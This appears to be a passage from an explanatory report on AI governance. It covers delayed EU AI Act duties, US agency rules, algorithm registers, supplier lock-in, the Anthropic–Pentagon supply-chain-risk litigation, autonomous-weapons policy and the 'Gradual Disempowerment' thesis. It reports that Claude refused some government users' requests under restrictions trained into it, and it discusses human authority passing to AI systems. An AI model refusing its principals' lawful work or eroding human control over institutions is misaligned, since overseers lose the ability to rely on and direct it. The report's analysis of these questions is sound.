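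None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but six days before that deadline an amending law postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody can yet measure whether the duties improve decisions. Supporters of the delay can argue that firms need more time to prepare, but the people these systems assess must wait 16 months longer for protection.

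US federal agencies have had similar duties since April 2026 for what the government calls high-impact AI. Under a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, they must test a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its users and give people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system or obtain a waiver from its own chief AI officer. Each agency decides for itself whether a system meets the "principal basis" test that triggers these duties.

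### Public registers

A register lets outsiders find out that a system exists. People affected by Robodebt or Michigan's fraud software had to work this out from their own cases. A register works only if institutions fill it in. Britain made entries in its algorithm register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that it held only 33 records in January 2025.

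New York City tried a similar approach with private employers. Since July 2023, those that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish the results of a yearly check for racial and sex bias. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 such reports. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because the duty covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no report is exempt or ignoring the law.

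The US federal inventory shows that a government can produce a long list when a central office demands one every year. But a list of systems does not show how often they are wrong. A more useful register would give each system's error rates, the date of its last test and how many of its decisions officials overturned. Journalists or auditors could then see which systems to examine first.

### What an institution loses to its supplier

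Houston's school district could not inspect the formula it used to dismiss teachers. Under the 2026 banking guidance, banks should compare a purchased model's output with real outcomes even if the supplier withholds its code. An institution can do this without the code if it keeps its own records of predictions and results.

A system built on a supplier's language model is hard to change, because the agency that buys it usually cannot retrain the model. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version, and earlier test results may not hold for the new one. The agency can check for this by rerunning a fixed set of test cases after every update, provided its contract requires the supplier to announce updates in advance.

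The cost of switching can keep an agency with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Suppose an agency pays £1 million a year for a system and a rival supplier offers one for £800,000. If moving the data and retraining staff would cost £1.5 million, the agency would need seven and a half years to recover the money. Its current supplier can therefore charge more than the rival or ignore complaints for a long time. Contract terms that let the agency export its data and decision records in a usable form reduce this cost, but the agency has the most power to obtain them before it signs.

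### Who sets the limits on military use?

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to limit how its customer used the system it supplied. Palantir, by contrast, denied responsibility for the data its targeting software relied on.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and the military was using its Claude models on classified networks. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon accepted a usage policy for government customers in March 2025 but six months later asked for the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the designation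 barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

The government argues that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how to fight, within the law. Anthropic had trained some of its restrictions into Claude, which had refused some government users' requests. Officials feared that a defence system relying on Claude might fail when they needed it. Voters cannot remove a supplier, yet one with that much influence could in effect veto a military operation.

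Anthropic argues that it stated its terms openly and that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. It says Congress wrote the supply-chain risk law to stop hostile actors from sabotaging government systems, and that the government used the law to punish a company for speaking about AI safety. If the government can do this over a contract term, any supplier that refuses a demand risks the same treatment.

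Two courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeal court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a risk under the law in question | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Training restrictions into Claude | Not enough without hostile intent | Enough, whatever the motive |
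| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice and chance to respond | Inadequate | Adequate, given the urgency |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld, 2 to 1 |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) points out that the different laws explain part of the conflict. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology days before calling it a danger, according to MeriTalk. The majority in Washington relied on the failed negotiations, and noted that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy.

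Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority still considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

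On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision had been reported by early December, so the ban on using Claude in Pentagon work stood.

The government's worry about hidden restrictions is reasonable, but it applies to every company that trains a language model. Lin found Claude no riskier than any other model whose workings outsiders cannot see. The Pentagon is moving to OpenAI and Google and had completed about two-thirds of the switch by June. The switch reduces its dependence on Anthropic, but it still depends on how other suppliers train their models.

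Anthropic's limits also gave the public only weak protection, because a contract term binds the Pentagon only while it uses that supplier. A law against mass surveillance or certain autonomous weapons would apply whichever model the Pentagon bought.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so a commander might exercise judgement by choosing where and when a weapon may attack.

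Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them, and developers must test them under realistic conditions. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or mass attacks. The exemption makes sense when people have no time to decide, but the Patriot shootings show that supervision can be of little use in those conditions. Maven also falls outside the reviews, because it suggests targets and people order the strikes. The pending update of the directive could change any of these rules.

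Governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many want a treaty that bans weapons no human can control and regulates the rest. Others, including the US and Russia, have argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further talks, but its resolutions are not binding. Willing states could agree on a treaty among themselves faster, as they did with landmines, but it might leave out the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

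### Will institutions still need people?

All these controls depend on somebody having the power and the motive to enforce them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly weaken both.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. People who are unhappy can strike, resign, refuse an order or stop paying. If AI does most of the work, these threats lose their force. Voters and shareholders may keep their formal authority while real authority passes to systems that few people understand. This can happen without any AI rebelling, because each firm or government that delegates more may only be trying to keep up with its rivals.

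A government has less financial reason to protect wages when less of its revenue comes from taxing them. For example, if taxes on wages provide 80% of its revenue, a bad policy that cuts wages by 10% costs it 8% of that revenue. If most of its revenue comes instead from companies run largely by AI, and wages provide only 20%, the same policy costs it 2%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil-funded states, which depend less on their citizens' work. They also argue that losses of influence reinforce each other, because people who gain wealth from AI can use that wealth to shape politics and culture, and that the result could become permanent.

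One reply is that people can have power without being economically useful. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many democracies, and Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and that its courts, police and army still consist of people who can refuse an unlawful order. An institution staffed largely by machines would lack that protection.

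Another reply is that AI could strengthen citizens as well as institutions. A person with a capable AI adviser could read a benefit decision, find the faulty rule and write an appeal in minutes. This would help only if the adviser acted in the user's interest and the institution had to answer the appeal. Governments could also choose to keep people in certain roles, though a country that did so alone might fall behind its competitors.

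The evidence so far gives the argument limited support. Robodebt removed officers who might have noticed wrong debts, but journalists and courts, whose power did not depend on the victims' economic value, still helped to stop it. One agency's failure cannot show whether whole societies will lose control. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure human influence over institutions. Governments could begin by tracking how often officials reject a system's recommendation, how long they spend on each decision and whether complaints lead to changes in the system.
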